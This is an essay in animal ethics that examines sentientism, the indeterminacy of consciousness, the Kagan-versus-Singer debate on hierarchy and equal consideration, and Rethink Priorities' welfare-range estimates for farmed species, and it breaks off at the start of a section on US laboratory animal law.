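People who reject any preference for humans still prefer some beings to others. Singer counts the interests of a hen but not those of a tree, so Kagan calls him a "sentientist". Kagan thinks the preference for sentient beings and the preference for humans both rest on widely shared intuitions. He argues that if favoring sentient beings is not mere prejudice, then neither is favoring humans. This comparison threatens the argument that biology has no moral weight, because that argument starts from the premise that sentience gives a being moral standing.

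### Preferring the conscious

Lee (2022), in *Speciesism and Sentientism*, examines the comparison by setting out Singer's case against speciesism as a short argument:

1. Equal interests matter equally.
2. Speciesism gives human interests more weight than the equal interests of other animals.

Therefore, speciesism is false.

Something is in a being's interests if it makes that being better off, and two interests are equal if they change the welfare of their owners by the same amount. To attack sentientism in the same way, a critic need only put "conscious beings" in place of humans and "non-conscious beings" in place of other animals. (Lee uses "sentientism" for the view that consciousness of any kind matters, with or without pleasure and pain.)

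Lee thinks the second argument fails because it needs non-conscious victims who have interests. Nearly everyone accepts that an octopus can be better or worse off, but only a minority of philosophers think the same of plants or corporations. One can deny that non-conscious things have interests without thinking that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a non-conscious thing has interests only if it can want something, and several philosophers deny that it can. Others similarly deny that it can have knowledge or friendships.

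A formula brings out the difficulty. Let w be the amount by which an interest affects its owner's welfare, and m the degree to which it matters morally. The critic takes sentientism to be this claim:

for every interest x of a conscious being and every interest z of a non-conscious being, if w(x) = w(z), then m(x) > m(z)

If non-conscious beings have no interests, the claim is true, but only because nothing could make it false. The opposing claim, which ends with m(x) = m(z), is then true for the same reason. Lee concludes that the formula misrepresents the view. He proposes that sentientism is the claim that consciousness is what makes a being able to have interests. On this account, Singer thinks the tree has no interests to discount.

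A speciesist could try to copy this move by claiming that only humans have interests. She would then have to deny that a dog is any worse off for having a broken leg. If she admits that the dog is worse off but says this doesn't matter, she has to reject the widely accepted principle that any being with a welfare counts morally.

Lee replies to Kagan's point about intuition that two claims can both rest on intuition without being alike in other ways. This seems right, and it shows that opponents of speciesism can prefer conscious beings without contradicting themselves. But it does not amount to a defence of sentientism, because it leaves open whether some non-conscious thing has interests. It also protects a boundary at consciousness better than one at pleasure and pain. If a being could have experiences and projects but no pleasure or pain, Singer's charge against speciesists would also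 apply to someone who ignored its interests.

Lee's account gives biological differences no moral weight of their own. A tree consists of living cells, but this does not give it interests. An octopus has interests even though its brain is very unlike a human's.

### When nothing settles what "conscious" refers to

Birch (2022) raises a harder problem for using consciousness as a moral boundary. It arises for type-B materialism, a popular view on which consciousness is a physical property but nobody could discover this by analysing the concept of consciousness. People acquire that concept by attending to their own experiences, and it contains little or nothing about brains or causal roles.

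Suppose scientists finish studying human consciousness and find two properties that always accompany it. One, which Birch calls F, is a high-level functional property, perhaps the availability of information to many processes at once. The other, N, is the neuronal mechanism that realizes F in humans. N probably involves the neocortex, so a hen would lack it, but she might have F through a different mechanism. Whether she is conscious would then depend on whether "conscious" refers to F or to N. Birch borrows the philosopher David Papineau's argument that nothing determines which of the two the word refers to.

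People's beliefs usually help to fix what their concepts refer to. The belief that platypuses are egg-laying mammals, for example, helps to connect the concept of a platypus with the right animal. But type-B materialists think that many common beliefs about consciousness, such as that it is irreducible to anything physical, are false, and that the rest have too little content to help. Deferring to experts doesn't help either, because they learned the concept from their own experience like everyone else.

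The philosopher Peter Carruthers compares the concept to the phrase "that sort of neighbourhood". Suppose a man has used the phrase only for places with little poverty and few guns. If he visited a country where the richer districts had many guns, his reaction might show which feature he had been tracking. But nobody can experience a hen's mental states from the inside and react to them, and Carruthers thinks there is no fact about how anyone would react.

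Nicholas Shea suggests another way to settle the matter. A concept might refer to whatever explains the successful predictions people make with it, such as the prediction that someone who consciously sees a thing will probably remember it. Birch replies that F and N explain these successes equally well in humans, one in terms of cognition and the other in terms of neurons. Predictions about hens might distinguish F from N, but we could call such a prediction successful only if we had already decided that hens are conscious.

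This differs from ordinary uncertainty about crabs, which further research could reduce, because someone who knew everything about a hen's brain would still have no answer. The problem also affects many more animals than the vagueness that evolution produces. Some animals were presumably borderline cases when the layered neocortex was evolving, but few living animals are. The choice between F and N affects birds, fish, octopuses and insects.

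Birch connects this with ethics by proposing that interests that register in conscious experience deserve higher priority than those of a being that behaves similarly but is not conscious. It follows that there may be no fact about whether a hen's interests deserve that priority.

Some functionalists can avoid this result. If "pain" means a state with a certain causal role, as David Lewis thought, then the hen's state either plays that role or does not. But Birch notes that Carruthers worries about having to choose between functional properties described at different levels of detail, so the problem can return for a functionalist who has not said how finely to describe the role. A follower of Lewis might also find that "consciousness" could mean either the role or the state that plays it in humans, and would then have to decide which meaning to use in ethics.

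An earlier draft of Birch's paper, *Ethics and the Mind-Body Problem* (2021), considers four rules for acting when an animal's consciousness is indeterminate:

1. Choose F or N as the mark of morally important consciousness, and apply the choice consistently.
2. Treat the animal exactly as if it were conscious.
3. Treat it as if it were conscious, but give absolute priority to animals that are determinately conscious.
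4. Treat it as if it were conscious, but give extra weight to animals that are determinately conscious.

The first rule adapts the philosopher Robert Williams's proposal that a person may do anything that is not determinately wrong as long as her choices are consistent. But a single arbitrary choice would then govern how she treats almost every animal that is not a mammal.

Suppose a charity can relieve equally strong pain-like states in cows or in hens. Under rule 3, it should help one cow before any number of hens. Under rule 4, with a multiplier of two, one cow counts for as much as two hens, but there is no obvious reason to choose two rather than ten. Rule 2 avoids both problems by counting the cow and the hen equally. Birch objects that determinacy seems to matter at least a little. If a bystander could save only one of two beings from torture, and only one was determinately conscious,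 ignoring that difference would seem wrong.

Birch objects to the other rules by imagining a species of bird that has evolved ethical thought. The birds form a concept of consciousness by attending to their own experiences, and it is indeterminate whether that concept refers to F or to the bird mechanism that realizes F. Under rule 1, they could choose the bird mechanism and conclude that humans lack the morally important kind of consciousness. Rules 3 and 4 would also let them give humans lower priority than birds. Birch finds every option troubling and counts this against type-B materialism.

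The claim that biology has no moral weight concerns beings with the same experiences, so nobody can apply it to hens if there is no fact about whether hens have experiences. Rules 3 and 4 would let a mammalian brain mechanism affect how much an animal counts, although nobody has shown that it does anything morally important that the bird mechanism does not.

The case of the thinking birds also suggests a reason to choose F. It is the only candidate meaning shared by their concept and the human one, so if both species chose it, neither would have grounds to give the other less moral weight. This is a moral reason for choosing a meaning, not a discovery about consciousness. Someone who preferred N would not be mistaken about brains, but she would have to accept that the birds could give her less moral weight on the same grounds.

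### Kammerer's case for ethics without sentience

In *Ethics without sentience*, Kammerer argues that if materialism is true, phenomenal consciousness is probably not especially important morally. In his view, materialists have two main options. They can be strong illusionists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist, or they can hold that it exists but is not what it seems to be in introspection. If strong illusionism is true, phenomenal consciousness cannot give any real being moral standing. Frankish (2024) acknowledges that some people find illusionism ethically objectionable for this reason, and thinks illusionists should take the worry seriously.

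Kammerer's first argument against the second option is a version of the indeterminacy argument. Brain processes in other species will resemble the human ones in some respects and not in others, and often no fact will settle whether the resemblance is close enough. People would have to decide what to call conscious, and he thinks moral status should not depend on a decision about words.

Kammerer's other argument concerns how we know that pain is bad. When we attend to our own pain, its badness seems far more obvious than most moral claims. But introspection also makes pain seem non-physical and immediately known, and materialists think it is wrong about that. If introspection is badly mistaken about the nature of pain, we have reason to doubt it about the badness of pain too. Kammerer concludes that introspection is much weaker evidence than people suppose that pain is bad because of how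 it feels. The belief could still be true, but it would need the same scrutiny as other convictions that once seemed obvious, such as the ancient Greek acceptance of slavery.

Kammerer suggests basing ethics on desires instead. An animal's pain would then be bad because the animal wants it to stop. Scientists can study desire's causal role from outside, so he thinks neither argument applies to it in the same way. The biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins already recommends relying on what animals want until the science of consciousness improves, and Kammerer would make the change permanent. He doesn't expect desire to provide a sharp moral boundary. On some views, even bacteria value certain conditions in a rudimentary way, while humans can want something to flourish and also want to keep caring about it. He thinks such differences in sophistication matter morally.

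Dung replies in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* that widespread indeterminacy follows only from type-B materialism. Materialists can instead hold that the ordinary concept of consciousness includes ideas about what conscious beings do. For example, a person who reports an object is usually conscious of it, and a system that only looks up its responses in a table is not conscious. Such ideas could help fix what the concept refers to, much as "the clear liquid that freezes at 0 °C" helps pick out water. Levy (2024), by contrast, describes phenomenal consciousness as the one sense of "consciousness" that nobody can specify in functional terms.

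Some borderline cases would remain, but Dung thinks they are acceptable in ethics. Suppose someone ought to give $10 a month to charity but need not give $1 million. Adding one cent presumably never turns a clear duty into a clear absence of duty, so for some amounts there is no fact about whether she ought to give them. Any other physical basis for moral status, including desire, would also have borderline cases.

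Dung recommends giving up type-B materialism because it is more contentious than the moral importance of consciousness. If three claims cannot all be true, it is reasonable to drop the one with the least support, even though it may look odd to choose a theory of mind because it suits one's ethics. Dung's recommendation therefore depends on whether type-B materialism has the least support of the three.

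Dung argues that introspection can be wrong about some things and still reliable about others, just as a colour-blind witness may be wrong about a car's colour but right about its number plate. Introspection may be wrong about whether pain is physical but right about when a person is in pain, and materialists rely on it for that. He thinks the judgement that pain is bad is also reliable, since it amounts to "whatever this is, it's bad", and "this" could refer to a brain process. He adds that the practice of anaesthesia is independent support for the importance of consciousness, since people care much less about damage signals in a patient who feels nothing.

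Kammerer had anticipated part of this. In his view, people know that pain is bad through their concept of how pain feels, not by observing its badness. If nothing real fits that concept, they cannot assume that what they learned from it applies to the brain process they actually have. His later reply, *Sentientism still under threat* (2024), also rejects Dung's defence.

Dung seems to have the stronger argument about introspection, at least for ordinary pain. A man who burns his hand doesn't become less sure that the pain is bad when he reads that it is a brain process. But his confidence doesn't show that the feeling makes it bad. He also desperately wants the pain to stop, and Kammerer could say that the pain is bad only because of this desire. Only cases in which someone has the feeling without the desire, or the desire without the feeling, would help to decide between these explanations.

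Whichever of them is right, tissue does not become morally important. If Kammerer is right, the case against giving it weight may even be easier to make, because functionalism about desire is less contested than functionalism about feeling. But the moral boundary would be wider and less definite. Someone who wanted to exclude bacteria would need to say which kinds of desire matter, and limiting them to desires that occur in a cortex would need as much defence as before.

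### Vulcans and zombies

Chalmers imagines Vulcans who are conscious but, unlike those in *Star Trek*, have no feelings that are good or bad. They consciously see, think, remember and imagine, and they pursue their projects without joy or frustration. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one for no reason. If he is right, the capacity for pleasure and pain is not necessary for moral standing, which is why he prefers to draw the boundary at consciousness in general.

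But Birch also considers an animal whose only experience is of slight brightness, and finds it plausible that this would not entitle it to extra moral priority. He reconciles the two cases by proposing that consciousness matters when a being's interests register in its experience. The Vulcan has goals it has thought about and endorsed, and it is aware of whether they succeed. The other animal cannot tell from its experience how its life is going. Most animals cannot reflect on their goals, so their interests register through pleasure and pain instead.

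This explains why a hen's pain matters without excluding the Vulcan. It is less clear why it should matter so much whether a being experiences the success or failure of its goals, and Birch allows that there may be no deeper explanation.

Philosophers also imagine zombies, which behave exactly like humans, with the same internal organisation, but have no conscious experiences. The philosopher Joshua Shepherd argues that people who stop requiring pleasure and pain for moral status because of Vulcans should also feel pressure to stop requiring consciousness. They might say that killing a Vulcan is wrong because it has projects, but a zombie seems to have projects too, unless having them requires consciousness. If it does not, anyone who excludes zombies needs another reason to think that experience makes the Vulcan's projects matter.

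There are reasons to doubt that a being that feels nothing can have a moral claim. Birch cites an experiment by Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues in which larger sums of money motivated people more than smaller ones, even when the amounts were shown too briefly to be seen consciously. This suggests, though it doesn't prove, that something in a person can represent value without her feeling anything. A simple learning algorithm also represents value, and few people think that this alone gives it a moral claim. But a zombie has friendships and lifelong plans, which the algorithm lacks, so doubts about the algorithm do not settle whether a zombie has a moral claim.

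The table compares four possible grounds of moral standing. Birch proposes that meeting his condition gives a being higher priority, and leaves open whether beings that don't meet it have some lesser claim.

| Ground of standing | Hen in pain | Vulcan | Animal that experiences only slight brightness | Zombie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure or pain | Yes | No | No | No |
| Experience of any kind | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
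| Interests that register in experience | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Goals or desires, felt or not | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

If functionalism about consciousness is true, zombies are impossible, but the choice between the last two rows still matters. A simpler system might have states that play the role of desire without the further organisation that feeling requires. Functionalists would have to decide whether such a system counted morally.

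None of the four grounds mentions what a being is made of, so two beings that are alike in feeling, consciousness and desire have the same standing on all of them. Biology could still matter indirectly, and the choice of ground affects how much. Suppose a biological naturalist is right that a silicon robot could want to keep its arm but could not feel or experience the loss of it. The robot then has no standing on the first three grounds, and its lack of living tissue explains why, but it does have standing on the fourth, so someone who removed the arm for no reason would wrong it.

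## Whether sentient animals count equally

A dog, a pig and a chicken that can feel pain and want it to stop meet all four grounds of moral standing compared above. People can agree about that and still disagree about how much each animal counts. One person might give the same pain equal weight in all three, while another might give it less weight in the chicken because a chicken lacks many of the mental abilities of a dog or a pig.

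### Equal interests and different treatment

Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975) popularized the principle of equal consideration, which gives equal interests the same weight, whoever has them. Valadez's *Problems with Sentientist Politics* quotes a later wording, which covers "the like interests of all those affected by our actions". Two animals can have equal interests even if they are not equally intelligent.

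The principle permits different treatment because animals have different interests. A child has an interest in learning to read and a pig has none, so a government that schools only the child does not wrong the pig. Two animals can also have the same kind of interest to different degrees. In Singer's example, a slap that would make a baby scream would hardly bother a horse, which has thicker skin. Slapping the baby is worse because the baby feels more pain. But some heavier blow would hurt the horse just as much, and if it is wrong to cause a baby that much pain for no good reason, it is equally wrong to cause a horse that much.

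Intelligence can increase or reduce the suffering a harm causes. A woman who knew that kidnappers planned to experiment on her would dread it for days, whereas a mouse awaiting an experiment would not. But a wild animal in a trap cannot understand that its captors only want to tag it and let it go, so it may be more frightened than a person who could be told this.

Singer treats death separately from suffering. He thinks a self-aware being that makes plans usually loses more by dying than one without these abilities. Someone who rescues a man from a fire before a pig may therefore be giving equal consideration to the interests of both, but the same reasoning would not justify ignoring the pig's burns.

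### The weight of a harm

A simple formula separates what an animal feels from how much it counts:

weight of a harm = intensity × duration × status multiplier

Under equal consideration the multiplier is 1 for everyone. In a hierarchy, people usually get 1 and animals get less.

Suppose a dog, a pig and a chicken each have a broken leg and feel exactly the same pain. It lasts three hours and has an intensity of 6, on a scale where 10 is the worst pain a human can feel. Intensity times duration is 18 for each animal. These numbers are illustrative.

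| View | Dog | Pig | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal consideration | 18 × 1 = 18 | 18 × 1 = 18 | 18 × 1 = 18 |
| Hierarchy of capacities | 18 × 0.5 = 9 | 18 × 0.5 = 9 | 18 × 0.2 = 3.6 |
| Hierarchy that favours dogs | 18 × 0.8 = 14.4 | 18 × 0.3 = 5.4 | 18 × 0.2 = 3.6 |

In the second row, the dog's pain counts as much as the same pain in two and a half chickens. If a vet discovered that the intensity of the chicken's pain was only 3, she should correct the intensity and leave the multiplier unchanged. Under equal consideration, the chicken's figure would fall from 18 to 9, though the chicken would matter as much as before.

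Real cases are harder because nobody has such numbers. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* gives the example of choosing between a campaign against docking pigs' tails and one against trimming chickens' beaks. Fischer, in *Beyond ordinal scales*, points out that standard tools for assessing animal welfare only rank conditions. A farm inspector can use them to judge that one cage is worse than another, but not that it is twice as bad, and multiplication requires knowing how much worse it is.

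### Regan and equal inherent value

Tom Regan defended a different kind of equality in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). He argued that every "subject-of-a-life" has equal inherent value. A subject-of-a-life has beliefs, desires, memories, emotions, some sense of its future, and a welfare of its own. To avoid borderline cases, Regan argued mainly about mentally normal mammals at least a year old. These include adult dogs and pigs, but it is less certain whether chickens are subjects-of-a-life.

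Regan objected that utilitarians treat individuals like cups, which matter only because of the sweet or bitter liquid in them. On his view, the cup itself has value. Suppose researchers could spare thousands of dogs a mild ache by causing one pig terrible pain. A utilitarian who added up the animals' weighted pain would have to approve if the dogs' total was larger than the pig's. Regan would not, because he thought the pig has a right that such totals cannot override.

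He also denied that inherent value comes in degrees. If it rose with intelligence or virtue, he argued, people with less of it might rightly have to serve people with more, which he regarded as plainly unjust.

But Regan thought some harms are worse than others. In his best-known example, four people and a dog are in a lifeboat that can hold only four. He would throw the dog overboard, because he thought death would harm any of the people more than it would harm the dog. He would do the same even if it meant sacrificing a million dogs. His kind of equality therefore protects animals from being used for others' benefit, but gives them little help when someone has to choose whom to save.

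The political philosopher Alasdair Cochrane argues that every sentient animal has equal moral worth because having interests is all or nothing. Valadez, following Federico Zuolo, replies that having money is all or nothing too, yet some people have more of it than others. This is a good reply to Cochrane, but it does not refute Singer's principle, which compares interests and does not require every animal to have the same number of them.

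Valadez also imagines a starving family whose only food is fish. Cochrane would let them eat the fish because the family's interest in living is stronger. Valadez doubts that Cochrane can say this while also holding that fish are our moral equals and that nobody may treat them as things to use. The lifeboat case does not remove the difficulty, since the family would be killing the fish to use their bodies. Singer has less trouble because he is willing to weigh the two interests.

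### Kagan's hierarchy

In *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), Shelly Kagan argues against "unitarianism", his name for the view that everyone with moral standing has the same status. He thinks status rises with psychological capacities such as complex thought, planning, self-awareness and choosing one's own goals, so people have a higher status than dogs, and dogs have a higher status than much simpler animals. Kagan still condemns factory farming. Even if a chicken's pain counts only a fifth as much as the same pain in a person, severe pain in a chicken can easily outweigh the benefit of a slightly cheaper meal.

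One of Kagan's main arguments concerns fairness. Many people think a benefit should go to whoever is worse off, other things being equal. Suppose a contented mouse's life contains 2 units of welfare and a poor, sickly woman's life contains 50. The mouse is far worse off, so if the two have the same moral status, fairness seems to require helping the mouse first. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that the mouse has a weaker claim because of its lower status.

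A utilitarian who only adds up welfare can avoid this conclusion, because he gives no priority to the worse off. Another unitarian could measure how badly off an animal is by comparing its life with the best life it could have had. The woman would then count as badly off, unlike the contented mouse.

Even if Kagan is right about fairness, it does not follow that equal pains should get unequal weight. A mouse may not be entitled to as much welfare as a person, but its inability to make plans does not make a pain of intensity 6 any less unpleasant for it. Someone could accept a hierarchy for rights, fair shares and death and still use a multiplier of 1 for pain. Few people's intuitions about the mouse and the woman are likely to be about pain, since the example does not mention any.

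Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, calls the hierarchical view "very hard to defend". In support, it cites critical reviews of the most systematic defence, presumably Kagan's book. The existence of critical reviews is weak evidence by itself, and a hierarchist could point out that unitarianism also has surprising consequences.

### Levels based on vulnerability and need

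Valadez proposes levels of moral status without claiming that some animals are worth more than others. In his view, an animal's level reflects how much care, labour and money people should devote to protecting it. Complex animals get a higher level because they are vulnerable to more kinds of harm, lose more if they die or suffer irreparable injury, and need more care and social contact as they develop.

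He tentatively suggests four levels. Humans come first, followed by "animal persons" such as great apes and bottlenose dolphins, then "animal selves" such as cats, dogs, cows and pigs, and finally simple sentient animals such as toads, crabs and sardines. He does not say where chickens belong.

Valadez thinks equal consideration stops being egalitarian once people take account of animals' capacities. A gorilla must eat for hours every day, whereas a ball python can go for months without food, so comparing their interests in eating requires considering what kind of animal each one is. This is true, but equal consideration already gives the gorilla's interest more weight if missing a meal harms it more, since Singer does not claim that all interests in food are equal.

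The same point limits what levels of moral status can add. A chimpanzee can suffer lasting trauma from losing its companions, and a frog probably cannot, which is a good reason to spend more on protecting chimpanzees' social lives. But the formula already includes this difference, because isolation causes the chimpanzee intense and lasting distress and the frog little or none. A higher multiplier would count the chimpanzee's complexity twice. If both animals had the same pain for the same time, their different vulnerabilities to other harms would not explain why the chimpanzee's pain should count for more.

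Valadez's levels may work better as a guide to spending. He objects that if all sentient animals were moral equals, people could not justify spending so much more on human medicine than on treating frogs and squirrels. An advocate of equal consideration could reply that illness harms people more, but this might not justify the whole difference, and she may have to accept that current spending is unfair.

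Valadez also thinks his theory protects people with profound cognitive disabilities, because they need more care. But a man who cannot form life plans has none to lose, so he is less vulnerable than other people on some of Valadez's criteria. Valadez could give him the level typical of humans, since laws usually apply to groups. But Valadez would then be judging the man by what is normal for his species, as Carl Cohen did, and would face McMahan's objections to that.

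Status might instead depend on how sentient an animal is. Godfrey-Smith expects sentience to come in degrees, and credits the philosopher Selim Berker with pointing out that worthiness of consideration can too. On this view, the interests of more clearly sentient beings would be more worthy of consideration. But "more clearly sentient" could mean that an animal is more likely to feel pain, or that it feels pain more intensely. The first difference should be counted in the probability of sentience and the second in the intensity of the pain, so only a further difference would need a multiplier for status.

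### Estimating welfare ranges

A welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst a being can feel at any one time. If a chicken's worst pain is milder than a human's, a chicken will sometimes have less at stake than a human, even if their interests receive equal consideration.

From 2021 to 2023, the philosopher Bob Fischer and others at Rethink Priorities estimated the welfare ranges of eleven farmed species relative to humans. They assumed unitarianism and hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse. Nobody can directly measure how intense an animal's feelings are, so they started from theories of what feelings do. Feelings might represent things as good or bad, let an animal compare options on a single scale, or help it learn.

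The researchers then reviewed the evidence on more than 90 traits that might indicate differences in these functions, such as parental care, having a concept of oneself, and reversal learning (the ability to stop responding to something that used to bring a reward). They combined the results in several models and used simulations to produce a range of estimates for each species.

Rethink Priorities also adjusted for the possibility that some animals experience more in an hour than we do because their experience runs faster. One possible sign of this is the rate at which a flashing light begins to look steady to the animal. Rethink Priorities estimated a probability of about 70% that there are morally relevant differences in the speed of experience, and about 40% that this flicker rate roughly tracks them. Finally, it reduced each estimate to allow for the chance that the species is not sentient.

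The published figures use 1 for the human welfare range. The last column gives the 5th and 95th percentiles.

| Species | Median estimate | Range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Crayfish | 0.038 | 0 to 0.491 |
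| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Crabs | 0.023 | 0 to 0.414 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The ranges overlap so much that the medians are poor evidence that a pig can suffer more than a chicken. Assuming that hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, Rethink Priorities is 70% confident that none of the four vertebrates in the table has a welfare range more than double that of another. It is 65% confident that their ranges are within a factor of ten of the human range. It published no estimate for dogs.

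Faunalytics' *The Moral Weight Project Explained* correctly warns that a figure of 33% does not make a chicken 33% as morally important as a human. But it also takes the figure to mean that a chicken's most extreme feelings might be about 33% as intense as a human's. The figure has already been reduced to account for the chance that chickens are not sentient, so the estimate of intensity if they are sentient should be somewhat higher.

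Multiplying the pain of the broken leg by a welfare range would also be a mistake, because the example already gives that pain the same intensity in all three animals. A welfare range limits how intense an animal's pain can be. If the worst pain a chicken could feel were 4 on the human scale, the chicken could not feel a pain of 6, but a pain of 3 would be as bad for it as for a human.

### How much the assumptions matter

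Rethink Priorities thinks that giving up hedonism might reduce its estimates for animals by about two thirds, but not by much more. Its *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that the choice of theory probably changes the differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten, because pleasure and pain are a large part of welfare on most theories. Someone who thinks friendship or achievement matters far more than pleasure could reasonably expect a bigger change.

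The evidence about traits is also patchy. Rethink Priorities lowered its estimates where evidence was missing, which may make them too low. But its review found few cases in which researchers had shown that an animal lacks a trait, which may make the estimates too high. Rethink Priorities accepts that this might justify reducing them by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%. It also recorded each trait as either present or absent, although animals can learn, plan or care for their young to very different degrees.

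Some of the results look odd. The median estimate of welfare range is higher for bees than for salmon, though Rethink Priorities finds it implausible that bees have the larger range. It kept the result because it had no principled way to correct it and people may be biased in favour of vertebrates.

Intelligence may make feelings more varied without making them more intense. Richard Dawkins has speculated that less intelligent animals might need stronger pain to learn the same lesson. If he is right, some of the traits that raised an animal's estimate should have lowered it.

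The balance between good and bad feelings matters too. In one of Rethink Priorities' illustrations, human welfare ranges from −50 to 50 and a chicken's from −5 to 5. A hen averages −2.5 in a conventional cage and −1.25 in a cage-free barn. Moving one hen from the cage to the barn therefore adds 1.25 units of welfare a year. This is 2.5% of the positive half of the human range, so the move does as much good each year as 0.025 years of healthy human life.

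The chicken's range could instead run from −9 to 1, which is still 10 units. If the cage again leaves the hen halfway to her worst state and the barn a quarter of the way there, the gain is 2.25 units, or 0.045 years. Two people who agree about the size of a chicken's welfare range could therefore still disagree by almost a factor of two about the value of the reform.

Fischer later edited a book based on the project, *Weighing Animal Welfare*, and describes its results as "tentative, proof-of-concept". Fischer still maintains in *New Open Access Book* that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than human ones. That general claim is more credible than any single number in the table.

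### Counting neurons

Some people would prefer to estimate welfare ranges by counting neurons. The chicken's wild ancestor has roughly 220 million neurons and a human has about 86 billion, a ratio of less than 0.003. Rethink Priorities' median estimate for chickens is more than a hundred times higher.

Rethink Priorities is sceptical of neuron counts but included them in one of its models as a compromise. That model accounts for much of the uncertainty at the bottom of its ranges. Without it, the 5th percentile for pigs would be about 0.20 instead of 0.005.

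The main objection is that nobody has shown that more neurons produce more intense feelings. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human, nearly all of them in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. If the total determined intensity, an elephant's worst pain would be about three times as bad as a person's. Men also have more neurons in the cortex than women on average, but nobody infers that men suffer more.

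A defender of neuron counts could count only the neurons involved in feeling. She would then need to know which neurons those are, and why adding more of them makes a pain stronger rather than, say, easier to locate. Another defence is that larger brains contain more conscious subsystems, each with its own feelings. Rethink Priorities left this idea out of its models because it is highly controversial. Rethink Priorities also notes that some ways of using neuron counts would raise the estimates for invertebrates.

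Functionalists have a further reason for doubt. If pain is a causal role, its intensity should depend on what the neurons do, such as how strongly they hold the animal's attention and override its other desires. The neurons in a small brain might do this as strongly as those in a large one.

Functionalism does not settle how to compare the intensity of pain across species. If intensity is the share of an animal's attention and motivation that a pain takes over, a bee's worst pain might be as intense as a person's. If it depends on how many levels of pain an animal can tell apart, animals with larger brains may be capable of more intense pain. Functionalists need to say which measure corresponds to how bad the pain feels, and a definition of pain's functional role does not obviously answer that.

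### Capacities and species

Functionalism also leaves open whether capacities should affect status. A functionalist can be a unitarian or a hierarchist. But if she thinks that a functional capacity such as planning raises status, it has to do so in every animal that has it, whatever tissue realizes it. Let C stand for all the capacities that determine status, and S for the multiplier:

if C(dog) = C(pig), then S(dog) = S(pig)

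The third row of the table of broken legs violates this rule if dogs and pigs have similar capacities. Justifying multipliers of 0.8 for dogs and 0.3 for pigs requires naming a relevant capacity in which dogs are superior. Dogs are unusually good at following human gestures, but it is hard to see why this should make a dog's pain more than twice as important as a pig's. An owner's bond with her dog may give her a reason to help it first, but it does not give the dog a higher status.

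The rule can also favour animals with very unfamiliar brains. In an experiment that Valadez describes, a dolphin called Natua got food for telling high sounds from low ones, and the researchers gradually made the sounds more alike. When they gave him a button for skipping a trial, he used it on the difficult ones. He seems to have been monitoring his own uncertainty, an ability known as metacognition. Valadez connects this ability with the neocortex in most animals, but he also cites evidence that honeybees, which have no neocortex, have some metacognition.

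A hierarchist who raises the dolphin's status for metacognition must therefore raise the bee's somewhat too, unless the bee is doing something different. The bee may avoid trials that resemble ones it got wrong, without monitoring its own uncertainty. That difference would be relevant because it concerns what the bee can do. The bee's lack of a neocortex would be relevant only as evidence of that difference.

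She might also define the capacity so narrowly that only humans have it, for instance by counting only plans that an animal can put into words. Functionalism permits this, but she would still have to explain why putting a plan into words makes the planner's pain matter more.

### Whether a hierarchy would rank people

A hierarchy of moral status based on capacities seems to rank people as well as animals. Some adults reason better, plan further ahead or have more self-control than others. If these abilities make a woman's pain count more than a pig's, it seems a brilliant woman's pain should count more than her less able neighbour's. Hardly anyone would accept that, and Regan's argument against degrees of inherent value relies on the same reaction.

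Kagan replies that status could rise in a few large steps, with all ordinary adults on the same step, rather than with every small increase in capacity. Suppose that a being with a capacity score of 70 or more gets a multiplier of 1, and one with a score between 40 and 69 gets 0.5. Two adults who score 80 and 95 then have the same status, and a dog and a pig that score 45 and 50 share a lower one.

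He defends the steps with what he calls practical realism, the idea that moral rules should suit the people who use them. People cannot measure one another's capacities precisely, and they could not learn or follow a rule with hundreds of levels. Differences between ordinary adults are also small compared with those between people and most animals.

This reply avoids ranking ordinary adults, but the steps create another problem. In the example, a being that scores 69 has half the status of one that scores 70, although the two are almost the same. Kagan can say that any workable rule has to draw lines somewhere, as the law does when it sets a voting age. But the voting age affects only when someone may vote, whereas this line would halve the weight of a being's pain.

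A critic could also object that practical realism makes human equality depend on our ignorance of people's capacities. An accurate test would remove one of the reasons for treating adults as equals. Kagan can answer that the rules would still have to be simple enough to live by and that people would probably misuse a finer ranking. These are good reasons not to rank people, but many believe that a less able neighbour's pain would matter just as much even if ranking were easy and safe.

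The steps also do not protect everyone, since a man with a profound cognitive disability might score no higher than a dog. Kagan's modal personism would raise the man's status because he could have been a person, but not necessarily to that of other adults. Unitarians can give his pain full weight without this extra principle, but they must also give full weight to the same pain in a chicken.

Practical realism would also let Kagan assign status to whole species, since a farmer cannot test every pig. Species would then be a rough guide to capacities, as age is to maturity. Such a rule could put all pigs on one level, but if dogs typically have similar capacities, it would have to put them on that level too.

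## How people and laws divide sentient animals

Legislators write rules for whole groups of animals because inspectors cannot test each animal's mind. Leaving a group out can be fair if its members are less likely to be sentient, have less at stake because of their capacities, stand in a different relationship to people, or would be impractical to protect. Several well-known distinctions in American and British law are hard to defend on any of these grounds.

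### Rats and mice in American laboratories

The Animal Welfare Act of 1966 is the main American law on laboratory animals. Its definition of "animal", as published on the government site govinfo, lists dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits, and lets the Secretary of Agriculture add other warm-blooded animals. But it excludes birds, rats and mice "bred for use in research". It also excludes fish and octopuses, because they are not warm-blooded.

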